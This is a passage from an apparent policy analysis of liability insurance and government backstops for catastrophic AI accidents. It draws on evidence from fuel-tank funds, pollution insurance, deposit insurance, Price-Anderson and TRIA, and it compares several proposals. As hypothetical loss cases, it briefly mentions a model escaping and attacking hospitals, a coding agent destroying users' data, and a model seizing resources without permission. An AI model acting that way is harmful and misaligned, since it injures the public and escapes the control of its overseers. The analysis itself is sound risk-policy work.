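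The developer would not buy such a policy voluntarily, because its project would be worth $0.6 billion with $50 billion of risk-priced cover and $1.4 billion without insurance. For this reason, Trout argues that insurance can correct the judgment-proof problem only if the law requires companies to buy it.

### What the example leaves out

Real developers choose between many levels of care. Suppose each extra $139 million spent on care halved the chance of disaster, starting from 2%. Society would want the developer to spend about $460 million, cutting the chance to 0.2%. The uninsured developer would spend $139 million and stop at 1%. With the free backstop above $10 billion, it would spend nothing, and the chance would stay at 2%. In this version, the backstop doubles the risk from the first model and also makes the second one worth training.

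The example counts only the assets that a developer could hand over to victims. The developer's owners would also lose future profits, which may be worth far more. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic's shares briefly valued the company at over $2 trillion when they began trading. If its owners expected a disaster to cost them a twentieth of that, they would stand to lose $100 billion, and spending $0.5 billion on care would be worthwhile for them without any insurance. But a backstop that kept the company in business would protect those future profits, so the moral hazard would be larger than the table suggests.

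A company's desire to survive can also make it less careful. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company can go bankrupt through either an accident or poor profits. If accidents are the main threat, the company may take more care than society wants. But when the main threat is poor profits, spending on safety brings bankruptcy closer, and the company takes less care than would be expected from its limited assets alone. Poor profits are probably the main threat for a start-up that is losing money in a race for customers.

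Other simplifications are that the developer and the insurer both know the odds, the disaster comes in only one size, and the developer cares only about expected profit. The AI model is also assumed to be worth the same to society as to its developer, although customers often gain more from a product than they pay for it. Another simplification is that courts always make the developer pay. If they did so only half the time, the uninsured developer's expected payment after a disaster would fall to $10 billion, the same as under the free backstop.

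Finally, the example treats a company as a single decision-maker. Iannucci and Tampieri (2025), in *Environmental Responsibility as a Strategic Driver for Insurance Decisions*, model a polluting company in which one department buys the insurance and another sets output and spending on cutting emissions. The premium rises with emissions, so it is risk-priced in a sense, but the production department does not count it among its costs. In the model, when the company buys more cover, that department produces more and spends less on cutting emissions.

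In the model, a third of the resulting rise in emissions comes from higher production and two-thirds from weaker pollution control, though those proportions depend on its simple cost and demand curves. The same thing could still happen at an AI company. If the finance department pays the premium and the research managers never see it, even a perfectly priced policy may do little to change how the company trains its models.

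### Underground fuel tanks

The clearest measurements of how the price of insurance affects the care people take come from American petrol stations. Their underground steel tanks corrode and can leak fuel into drinking water. Federal rules issued in 1988 required most tank owners either to buy insurance covering at least $1 million per leak or to join a state fund with similar protection.

Michigan, Illinois and Indiana all set up funds to pay for tank clean-ups. An owner typically paid about $100 a year for each tank, whatever its age, and a fuel tax covered most of the clean-up costs. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so its tank owners had to buy private insurance from July 1995.

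*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states before and after the change. Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. In 2004, one large insurer charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and a previous leak added 10 to 20%.

| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
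|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund throughout) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund throughout) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's original rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that the change prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

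Adverse selection is an unlikely explanation. Every owner had to have coverage, and the state funds were so cheap that practically everyone joined where they existed, so careful and careless owners could not sort themselves into different systems.

Both care and activity seem to have changed. About half of Michigan's additional improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout. These sites cut their number of tanks by 16%, while the number at similar Illinois sites hardly changed. The average number of tanks over 20 years old held steady in Michigan but rose by 31% in Illinois. The other half of the improvement came from sites that closed. Michigan's sites did not close at a higher rate than Illinois's, but the ones that closed had been leakier.

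The premiums help explain why. An owner with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them immediately instead of a year later. Borrowing the money a year earlier would cost roughly $2,700 under the assumptions Yin and colleagues use, so replacing the tanks early saved more than it cost. An owner in a state fund would have had the same borrowing cost but no saving on premiums.

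One reason for doubt is that Michigan's tanks were older and leaked more to begin with, so its leak rate had further to fall. Comparing percentage changes partly corrects for this. If Michigan's rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have ended at about 3.5 leaks per 100 sites. The actual rate was 27% lower than that. But the federal deadline could still have had a larger effect on a state with more old tanks.

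Owners with private insurance might also have failed to report leaks to avoid higher premiums. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, because the penalty for not reporting a suspected leak was $11,000 a day and inspectors checked the ground whenever an owner removed a tank. Federal officials told the researchers that they had no evidence of a difference in reporting. Nine more states later closed their funds, and Yin and colleagues call for repeating the study there.

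The study compares flat-rate cover with risk-priced cover, since everyone in it was insured. It gives a good idea of how much pricing matters, but it cannot show whether either kind of cover made owners less careful than they would have been without insurance.

The state funds could in principle have made owners take care without changing their prices, by refusing to pay those who broke the technical rules. A federal official told the researchers that fund managers often did not use this power. Owners and state legislators regarded payment as an entitlement, and refusing it would have left the pollution in the ground. The managers of a fund for AI accidents would face a similar choice between punishing a careless developer and helping its victims.

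### Pollution insurance in China

Studies from China do compare insured and uninsured companies, but their results conflict. China began national trials of pollution insurance in 2008, when its liability law and enforcement were fairly weak. Because insurance policies spread in stages, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *New evidence of moral hazard*, could compare changes at companies the policies had reached with changes at companies they had not yet reached. They found that insurance significantly reduced companies' efforts to treat water pollution. The effect was weaker in regions with strict supervision and at companies with strong environmental awareness.

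*Environmental Pollution Liability Insurance of Health Risk and Corporate Environmental Performance* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found instead that insurance improved companies' environmental performance. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. A company could spend less on treating water and still do better on a broader measure of environmental performance.

A study of Shenzhen helps separate the effects of premiums from those of cover. The city required electroplating and circuit-board companies to buy pollution insurance. *Pollution liability insurance and corporate environmental compliance in China* (2026), by Cassidy, Wu and Zhang, compares these companies with other industries and with a neighbouring city that didn't have the requirement. The requirement cut environmental violations by 0.48 per company a year, or 72%.

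Only about half of the companies bought the insurance, but violations fell among the others too. Companies probably expected their future premiums to depend on their record, so even those that had not yet bought a policy had a reason to improve it. This is the opposite of moral hazard, and it began before any insurer had taken on the risk.

An earlier draft by Cassidy and colleagues reported that insured companies committed about 0.09 more violations a year than uninsured ones. The researchers found evidence, which they call only suggestive, that this difference came from moral hazard and not from dirtier companies choosing to buy insurance. If so, moral hazard offset some of the benefit at insured companies, but its effect was less than a fifth as large as the average improvement.

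These results fit the model reasonably well. Cover on its own reduces care, a premium that depends on behaviour increases it, and the net effect depends on which is stronger. Chen and colleagues' finding about strict supervision also indicates that regulators can limit moral hazard even when insurers do not. But the studies measured violations and water treatment, which are routine and visible to inspectors, and neither measured catastrophic accidents.

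### Bank failures and rare disasters

Deposit insurance is a closer comparison for large losses. A government or an insurance fund promises to repay customers if their bank fails, often for a fee that does not depend on the bank's risk. Customers then have little reason to avoid a risky bank, and the bank can take more risk without paying more for its deposits.

In the early twentieth century, Kansas banks could choose whether to join a state deposit insurance system. Wheelock and Wilson (1995) found that members were more likely to fail than non-members. Yin and colleagues note that insured banks may have taken more risks, or risky banks may have been keener to join. The Kansas result alone therefore cannot show how large the moral hazard was.

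Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache later compared 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely, especially where institutions were weak and cover was generous. Comparing countries reduces the problem of banks choosing their own cover, but some selection remains because governments with fragile banks may be more likely to introduce deposit insurance.

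The bank evidence is a reason to be wary of generous guarantees, but part of it does not apply to AI accidents. Depositors have a contract with the bank and can withdraw their money if it seems unsafe, so deposit insurance removes pressure they would otherwise put on the bank. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would have no contract with the developer and no way to put pressure on it beforehand.

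Moral hazard may be weak for rare disasters because people neglect the risk even when they are uninsured, so they have few precautions to give up when they buy insurance. Behavioural economists widely accept that individuals buy too little insurance against unlikely but severe losses. Trout suggests that this psychology may explain why poorly priced American flood insurance has not caused more moral hazard.

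Jantsje Mol, Wouter Botzen and Julia Blasch tested for moral hazard in a laboratory experiment on compulsory disaster insurance. Participants could spend money to reduce the damage from a possible flood. Insurance reduced this spending when the chance of a flood was 15%, but not when it was 3%. A premium discount for taking precautions increased it.

This is mildly reassuring about AI catastrophes, if developers also consider them very unlikely. Trout argues that young companies neglect such risks and that their founders tend to be overconfident. However, the participants were protecting their own imaginary homes, whereas an AI developer would mostly harm other people. A family with flood insurance still does not want to lose its photographs or live in a hotel for six months. Trout expects moral hazard to be greater with liability insurance, because the insured party does not suffer such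 personal losses.

If uninsured developers took little care, a backstop could not reduce that care by much. But the developers would already be taking too much risk without one.

### What carries over to AI

The evidence from Michigan and Shenzhen is good reason to expect that a developer would respond to a premium that rewarded safety, but we can't infer from it how large the response would be. A fuel-tank insurer could look up a tank's age and material, which predict leaks well, and check its prices against the many leaks it saw each year. An AI insurer would have only a few frontier developers to compare and no similar record of catastrophes.

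The effect of insurance on care also depends on the size of the loss. A typical fuel leak cost about $125,000 to clean up, so a policy with $1 million of cover usually paid for nearly all of it. Cover weakens the motive for care most for losses like this, and risk-based pricing has the most to correct. The equivalent for a frontier developer would be a loss of perhaps a few billion dollars, which it could pay from its own funds but might insure instead. If a loss were several times larger than everything the developer owns, it would already lack most of the financial reason for care because it can lose no more than it owns, and partial cover might not weaken that reason further.

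Moral hazard should also be weaker for accidents that harm a developer's own customers. If a coding agent destroyed its users' data, many of them would switch to a competitor, and insurance would not bring them back. According to Trout, this market pressure leaves liability insurance with less influence over how careful developers are, whether it would make them more careful or less. If an escaped model attacked hospitals with no connection to the developer, the developer would not lose customers as directly, although governments and the public would surely react.

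The effect on activity is harder to judge from these studies. Insurance costs in Michigan were small compared with the cost of building a petrol station, and the state did not lose a larger share of its sites than Illinois did. A small premium might have equally little effect on a frontier developer's decision to train another model. A free backstop would matter most for projects that were barely worth doing, like the second model in the example, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of those there are.

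Human extinction does not fit this model. If *H* has no upper limit, the condition −*p*′(*s*) × *H* = 1 gives no sensible amount of care, because any further reduction in the risk would be worth any price. The decision is then whether to train the AI system at all. In an extinction, neither liability nor a backstop would change what the owners stood to lose.

A backstop could still raise the risk of extinction indirectly. The second model might have a small chance of killing everyone as well as its 2% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. If the backstop made that model worth training, it would add to the risk of extinction even though it covered only the smaller loss. The same would happen if the backstop led the developer to drop a safeguard against both.

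## Explicit backstops: who pays which part of a catastrophe

The US government runs explicit backstops for nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks, and most proposals for AI borrow from one or the other. Each divides the losses from a disaster into layers and makes a different party pay for each. A backstop's effect on safety depends on how much the company that could have prevented the disaster would still pay for each extra dollar of damage.

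### Nuclear accidents

Trout recounts that when the government began licensing commercial reactors, utilities largely stayed out of the market because they could not get affordable insurance. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to bring them in. The Act requires plant owners to carry insurance and caps their liability to the public. The amounts below come from the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

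| Damage to the public | Who pays | What the owner of one reactor pays of each extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $500 million | Private insurers | Nothing directly |
| $500 million to about $15.5 billion | Owners of all 95 covered reactors | About 1 cent |
| The next $750 million | The same owners, through a 5% surcharge | About 1 cent |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Nobody automatically; Congress decides whether to provide relief | Nothing |

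Owners pay nothing towards the second layer until an accident happens, and then owe up to about $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the charge falls equally on every large reactor, so the best-run plant in the country would pay as much as the one that had the accident. If the owner of a single reactor caused $100 billion of damage, it would owe the public about $166 million, or less than 0.2% of the damage.

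The owner would also lose the reactor, which is probably a much stronger reason to be careful. The NRC also requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up the site. It added this rule after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, because it worried that owners might not be able to afford the cleanup. The only insurer that sells this cover is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the utilities it insures, so they pay for one another's claims.

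A pool of insurance companies called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) provides the first $500 million of liability cover. Its engineers inspect each site, and it can add a surcharge for plants they consider riskier. Trout reports that the engineers' ratings correlate with the NRC's findings and with a private safety index, so the prices seem to reflect risk. But the average premium for a site was only about $1.5 million in 2025, and even double that would be a small expense for a nuclear plant. ANI has also stayed cautious about how much it will cover, and its maximum is not much higher than in 1957 after adjusting for inflation.

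#### Whether owners watch one another

Every plant owner pays for a large accident at any plant, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety. Reddy, a commentator on AI policy, thinks this partly explains why the nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants.

The timing suggests that money was not the main reason. Congress introduced the shared charges in 1975, capped at $5 million per reactor, but the industry set up INPO and NEIL only after Three Mile Island. That accident cost insurers about $71 million, well within the $140 million of private cover, so other owners did not have to contribute.

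The financial stake is still modest. If each of the other 94 reactors had a one-in-10,000 chance a year of an accident large enough to trigger the full charge, the owner of a single reactor would pay an average of about $1.5 million a year, roughly the same as an average site's liability premium. Owners probably worried more that another accident would turn the public against nuclear power.

#### The subsidy in the cap

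The liability limit is worth money to reactor owners because they do not have to pay for damage above it. If a reactor had a one-in-100,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected damage above the limit would be about $840,000 a year. With a one-in-10,000 chance, the expected damage above the limit would be about $8.4 million a year. There have been too few serious accidents to tell which probability is closer.

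Only part of this is a benefit from the Act. Even without a cap, a utility that owed $100 billion would probably go bankrupt and not pay the whole amount.

### Terrorist attacks

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, terrorism insurance almost disappeared. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) of 2002 requires commercial property and casualty insurers to offer it, though customers need not buy it, as InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026) explains. In return, the government pays part of the largest claims.

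The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* sets out the conditions for federal payment. The Treasury Secretary must certify an act of terrorism, which must have caused at least $5 million of insured losses. The government contributes only when certified attacks cause more than $200 million of insured losses in a year. Each insurer must also meet a deductible equal to 20% of its annual premiums. The government pays 80% of losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays 20%.

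For example, an insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $1.2 billion of claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, for a total of $400 million. The government would pay the other $800 million.

The Treasury must later recover 140% of its spending, $1.12 billion in this example, if the whole industry's losses stay below a threshold. PolicyRisk's *Government Sets $58 Billion Terrorism Insurance Threshold for 2026* puts the current threshold at $58.7 billion. That is close to the insured damage from the September 11 attacks, about $60 billion in 2025 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*. The Treasury recovers the money through a surcharge on premiums across the market, so customers of insurers with no claims pay as well. If an attack causes losses above the threshold,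 taxpayers might never get all their money back.

Above its deductible, an insurer pays only about 20 cents of each extra dollar of losses, and the government charges it nothing in advance for covering the rest. This would be a serious weakness in a scheme for AI, because a developer's decisions have a large effect on whether its models cause a disaster, whereas the owner of an office block has little influence over whether terrorists attack. An insurer with $10 billion of premiums and a $50 billion claim would pay $11.6 billion. Even if it could measure a developer's risk perfectly, it would have reason to charge for only the 23% of the damage that it expected to pay.

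As it stands, TRIA would not cover most AI accidents. It applies to a cyberattack only if the Treasury certifies the attack as terrorism, so it would presumably not cover damage from an escaped model with no terrorist behind it. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, told the Treasury that terrorism is probably a small part of the cyber risk companies want to insure, and recommended a separate federal programme.

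#### A temporary programme that stayed

Congress designed the programme to last three years and has renewed it four times. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it from the end of 2027 to 2034 (Roundtable Weekly, *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization*, 2026). The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 in September without opposition, but the two chambers still had to agree on a single text (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), there has been little success in finding a lasting private replacement.

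But the government has reduced its share. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the insurers' deductible rose from 7% of premiums in 2003 to 20% in 2020. It also warned that ending the programme could seriously disrupt the market. An AI backstop with an expiry date might therefore become permanent too, but Congress could make the industry bear more of the loss over time.

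#### The annual scenario exercise

TRIA also gives the Treasury a way to estimate losses from attacks that have never happened. Each year, its Federal Insurance Office asks insurers what an imaginary attack would cost them. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware attacks a large cloud provider. Insurers receive the exact location and assumptions about how long the cloud service stays down. They estimate their total losses, how much would fall within their deductibles and how much the government would pay.

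Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the government to run a similar exercise for AI disasters. They estimate that the terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. Insurers already employ people who can estimate the financial losses from a disaster scenario, and writing the scenario in detail could itself show officials which weaknesses to fix. Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI disaster could spread much further than most terrorist attacks, but think the only way to learn whether the method works is to try it.

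It seems worth trying at that price, but it would provide only half the information needed to set a premium. The insurers assume the attack happens and estimate its cost, without estimating how likely it is. An AI version could help Congress decide how large each layer of a backstop should be, but not how much to charge a particular developer. Its totals could also be falsely reassuring if insurers counted only the losses they cover, since many are starting to exclude AI from their policies.

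### A government insurer that charges for risk

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers directly. Anyone training a model above a threshold of effective compute (FLOP adjusted for algorithmic efficiency) would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run. The government would pay for the disasters the scheme covers. Developers would lose nothing directly from those disasters, so their financial reason to be careful would have to come from the fee.

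To set the fee, an agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely they are. Nobody can check most of the survey answers against events, so Trout would pay respondents using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers the question and predicts what the others will say. Answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted earn more. For example, "one in a thousand" would score well if 30% of experts chose it when the group expected only 15% to.

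The method works because people who hold an opinion tend to expect more agreement with it than other people do. An expert who thinks most respondents are honest can therefore expect to earn the most by being honest too.

Developers would still want to understate the risk to keep their fees down. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee, and having independent experts greatly outnumber developers. A developer might then exaggerate the risk from its competitors' models to raise those competitors' fees. Trout sees this as a protection against collusion, but it could also distort the results. The payments cannot correct a mistake that nearly all the experts share, because they reward surprising agreement and there are no disasters to test that agreement against.

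The fee might also do less for safety than Trout intends. He recommends basing it on effective compute, and his sample survey question is about how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount. Two developers using the same amount of effective compute would therefore pay the same fee, even if one had much better safeguards. Trout makes a similar criticism of the federal fees once charged to nuclear plants, which depended only on a plant's maximum power. For the fee to reward care, the survey would have to cover individual developers or specific safeguards.

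Trout would spend part of the fees on safety research, using a formula that favours projects with several backers. Under the standard version, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. A project to which one developer gave $100 million would receive no public money, but if four developers gave $25 million each, the total would rise to $400 million. This could help fund research that one company would have to pay for but all would benefit from. But fees spent on research can't be used to pay victims, so taxpayers would have to provide that money after a disaster.

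### Making developers pay for one another

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a developer causes more damage than it can pay for, the other frontier developers, rather than the government, should have to cover the rest. State guaranty funds already work this way when an insurance company fails.

In the main version of the plan, the developer responsible for a catastrophe pays until it has nothing left, and its competitors cover the shortfall. Its incentive to prevent a catastrophe is the same as without the scheme, but its competitors now have a reason to make it safer too. If a developer had to cover a quarter of any shortfall and thought a competitor had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of leaving $200 billion unpaid, its expected cost would be $50 million a year. That would justify spending a lot on inspecting the competitor or helping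 it become safer.

But the competitor would have to let the inspectors in. Nuclear utilities could show one another their plants without losing customers because they mostly served different regions, whereas frontier developers compete for the same customers. Friedman suggests exempting safety agreements from competition law and forming mutual insurers like those of large American law firms. These might work, but the nuclear industry organised its own inspections only after a frightening accident.

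The formula for dividing the bill also has a weakness. Friedman wants safer developers to pay less, but suggests measuring riskiness by compute, the number of parameters in a model, and revenue from AI. All three measure a developer's size, so a developer could reduce its share by operating at a smaller scale but not by testing more thoroughly.

Friedman would also consider rescuing a developer before it ran out of money, perhaps if it was close to an important safety discovery. Any failing developer could make that claim, and its competitors would be poor judges of whether it was true. He suggests treating the rescue as a loan, which would preserve some of the incentive if the developer survived to repay it. The other developers might also be short of money then, since a disaster this large could scare away their customers and investors.

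### Selling the risk to investors

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes covering extreme AI risks with catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets, so victims do not have to rely on anyone finding the money after a disaster. The developer pays the investors a yearly return, called a coupon. If a defined disaster happens, some or all of the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose that amount. Otherwise, they get their money back when the bond ends.

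The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand four to six times that on top as compensation for the uncertainty, which gives a coupon of 10 to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. That much cover equals only three or four days of Anthropic's revenue in mid-2026. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which is still small compared with the losses from a catastrophe.

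Safer developers would pay a lower coupon, based on an independent safety index. The effect would be slight at the starting size, because even doubling the coupon for a poor rating would cost the developer only $10 million a year. The developer would still pay for damage above the bond until its money ran out, so the bond would remove very little of its existing incentive to avoid damage.

Everyone would also have to agree on what counts as a disaster. A court judgment would establish who was responsible but might take years. A measurable event, such as a model gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, would release the money faster but might happen without serious harm. AI Frontiers suggests combining the two, so that the event sets the money aside and a court decides whether to release it.

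Bond prices could also indicate how large the risk is. AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the danger might be greater than officials had assumed. But investors might also refuse to buy because they disliked the contract's wording or feared losing money on the bonds just as their AI shares collapsed.

### A layered federal backstop

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) recommends that Congress prepare a version of Price-Anderson for AI. It cites an outline from an industry report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up. Under this outline, private companies would bear roughly the first $500 million of a loss, an industry pool would pay the next few tens of billions, and the federal government would backstop both. The industry report warns against copying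 TRIA, which it describes as a subsidy in practice, and cites evidence of moral hazard.

CSIS would build the scheme in stages. The government would first collect data on AI incidents and map which losses insurers no longer cover, because Congress would need that information to choose sensible limits. The law would also have to define in advance which model failures qualify, how large the losses must be and who decides. Without these definitions, the parties could spend years in court. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of damage from the NotPetya cyberattack, and settled more than six years after the attack.

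CSIS acknowledges that the nuclear model does not fit AI neatly. A reactor accident happens in a known place, and the reactor has an obvious owner to hold responsible. A fault in a widely used AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses that had each set up the model differently. An AI law would therefore have to divide the first layer between the developer and the businesses using its model.

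CSIS also argues that if private insurance proves sufficient, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. This overlooks moral hazard, because the promise of a payout can change what companies do long before anyone claims on it. TRIA has never paid out, yet it has shaped the market for terrorism insurance for more than 20 years.

### Funds with a flat levy

A simpler option is to tax the whole industry and use the money to compensate victims. The US oil spill fund got most of its income from a tax of a few cents on each barrel of oil, and careful and careless companies paid the same rate. For AI, the tax could be a fixed amount per unit of compute.

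Like the flat-rate state funds for leaking petrol tanks, such a levy discourages activity but doesn't directly encourage care. Suppose each model from a careful developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 billion loss, and each model from a careless developer has a 0.3% chance. If both train the same number, a levy that covers the expected losses would be $20 million per model. That is twice the expected cost to society of the careful developer's models ($10 million each) but only two-thirds of the expected cost of the careless developer's ($30 million each). The careful developer might therefore not build some worthwhile models, while the careless one might train too many.

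A fund can preserve companies' incentive to be careful by recovering its payments from whoever caused the harm, as the oil spill fund can. Its main role is then to pay victims quickly and to cover damages that the responsible company can't. The tax that finances the fund need not depend on how safe each company is, because a careless company is still liable for the harm it causes, up to the value of its assets.

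### Who would pay for a $100 billion accident

The following example compares the proposals, assuming each works as its supporters intend. Suppose one of five equally large developers causes $100 billion of damage and has $40 billion that victims could collect. Suppose also that under the layered plan, the developer pays the first $500 million and the five share the next $20 billion equally. The amounts are in billions of dollars.

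| Scheme | Responsible developer | Other developers | Investors | Government | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backstop | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Government insurance (Trout) | 0, after paying fees | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Shared liability (Friedman) | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Catastrophe bond of $100 million (AI Frontiers) | 40 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 59.9 |
| Layered backstop (CSIS) | 4.5 | 16 | 0 | 79.5 | 0 |

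The layered plan pays every victim, but it cuts what the responsible developer stands to lose by almost nine-tenths. A $500 million retention is only a third of what Anthropic agreed to pay over pirated books. CSIS does not propose a fee for the federal layer that could replace the lost incentive. Congress could restore that incentive by letting the government reclaim its payments from the developer, or by starting the federal layer only after the developer's money had run out.

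### The argument for a government backstop

Supporters of a government backstop usually argue that private insurance will run out, that the government will end up paying anyway, and that it is better to charge for this guarantee than to provide it for free.

#### Private capacity runs out

Private insurance can cover only so much. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by a fault in a popular model, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. The industry report includes a scenario with about $100 billion of direct losses. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* notes that the September 11 attacks caused more than $40 billion of insured losses, after which insurers restricted terrorism cover until governments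 stepped in.

The limit can move, though. Under TRIA, the insurance industry and its customers now ultimately bear most losses up to $58.7 billion, about the same, after inflation, as the insured losses that caused the original panic. CSIS also cites insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who expect a market for AI insurance to develop, as one did for cyberattacks.

Even where private insurance capacity runs out, the government may not need to replace it. Frontier developers are already spending enormous sums without the protection that nuclear utilities required before they would build. If a developer could not afford a fair price for the risk of a new model, the model might not be worth the danger. The case for government support is stronger for ordinary businesses that use AI, because they could lose their cover over a fault they had no way to prevent, in a model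 they had no way to inspect.

#### The government will pay anyway

Trout argues that a government cannot credibly promise to leave disaster victims without help or to let an essential industry collapse. That seems right about victims, because an elected government would probably not refuse all help to a city whose hospitals and power supply had failed.

However, the government can help victims without protecting a developer's owners. It could compensate the victims and then take whatever the developer had left, so the owners would lose as much as they would have without the government's help. A developer that is essential to the economy could also keep running under new owners. The argument therefore supports a promise to victims much better than a promise to companies.

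A formal promise might also cost more than the relief politicians would otherwise approve after a catastrophe. Under Price-Anderson, Congress has committed only to consider whether more help is needed if damage exceeds the last layer, so it could choose to pay for only part of the damage.

#### A priced promise is better

Whether charging for a backstop helps depends on how closely the fee follows the developer's behaviour. Suppose a developer has $40 billion to lose, and its owners see a 25% chance that the government would protect all of it. They would act as if they had $30 billion at stake. If the government then formally guaranteed all $40 billion, the owners would have only the fee at stake. To keep them as careful as before, the fee would have to fall by at least 75 cents for every dollar they cut from the government's expected cost. TRIA charges no advance fee, and the old nuclear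 fees did not depend on how carefully owners ran their plants.

Damage beyond the $40 billion is different because the developer has no more money to lose, so a promise to pay victims doesn't weaken its incentive to be safe. Even a crude fee for the backstop adds an incentive, as long as the fee falls somewhat when the developer becomes safer. The government should therefore start the backstop only where the developer's own money runs out, and charge for it.

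This would give owners a reason to keep less money in the company, because the less they kept there, the sooner the government would start paying. The law could limit payments to shareholders, or start the backstop at a fixed amount that every frontier developer had to be able to pay.

### Charging for a loss nobody could pay

A fee for the risk of human extinction would be a tax, since no government could pay claims afterwards. The fee could still make a developer more careful or stop it from training a model, because the developer would pay before anything happened. The fee could also fund safety research while there was still time to use the results.

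Setting the fee would be extremely difficult. If the government valued each of 8 billion lives at $1 million and ignored future generations, the loss would be $8,000 trillion. For a training run with a one-in-a-million chance of causing that loss, the fee would be $8 billion, which the richest developers could afford. At one in 10,000, it would be $800 billion, which no developer could pay. Evaluators would have to distinguish between these probabilities without ever having seen the event.

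Experts' estimates suggest that the fee could easily be too high for anyone to pay. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 5% chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event, and a tenth of the experts put it at 25% or more. If a single training run accounted for a thousandth of that 5%, its fee would be $400 billion. A fee that large would work as a ban, and a government that believed the estimate could refuse permission for the run instead of charging for it.

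A fee that was too low would be hard to detect. An insurer that undercharges for fires loses money when buildings burn, so it has a reason to correct its prices, but nobody would lose money by undercharging for extinction, because no claims would ever be paid. A private insurer or a bond investor could treat a premium for that risk as free income. Only officials could be made responsible for setting the fee carefully, and developers would press them to lower it when they had no record of losses to defend it with.

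## Protection nobody pays for: expected rescues and liability limits

A developer may take less care because it expects help that no law has promised. Economists call this "charity hazard" or "the Samaritan's dilemma", because helping people after a disaster can encourage them to be careless before one. An insurer would charge the developer a premium, ask about its testing and perhaps refuse to renew the policy, whereas a government that steps in after a disaster has done none of this.

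Suppose a developer has $40 billion that victims could collect, and its owners value its future profits at another $100 billion. A disaster that caused $200 billion in harm would bankrupt the company and cost the owners all $140 billion. A safeguard that cut the chance of this disaster by one percentage point would be worth $1.4 billion to them. Now suppose they see a 50% chance that the government would pay the victims and let them keep the company. The safeguard would then be worth only $700 million to them, so they would skip it if it cost $1 billion, even though it would reduce expected harm by $2 billion.

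If *q* is the chance of a full rescue, *A* the company's assets and *F* the value of its future profits, the owners' stake in avoiding such a disaster is

(1 − *q*) × (*A* + *F*)

The *q* in this formula is what the owners believe. If they expect a rescue and it never comes, they will have been just as careless as if it had, and the victims will not be fully compensated.

### Who gets the protection

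Free protection can be aid to the developer, its lenders or its victims, or a legal limit on what victims may claim. The legal limit is a promise, so it does not create charity hazard in the strict sense, but the developer still pays nothing for it.

| Form | Effect on care | Effect on how much developers build |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue of the company | Care falls, because owners keep their assets and future profits | Building rises, because failure costs owners less |
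| Guarantee for lenders | Little direct effect, but lenders have less reason to check on the company | Building rises, because borrowing gets cheaper |
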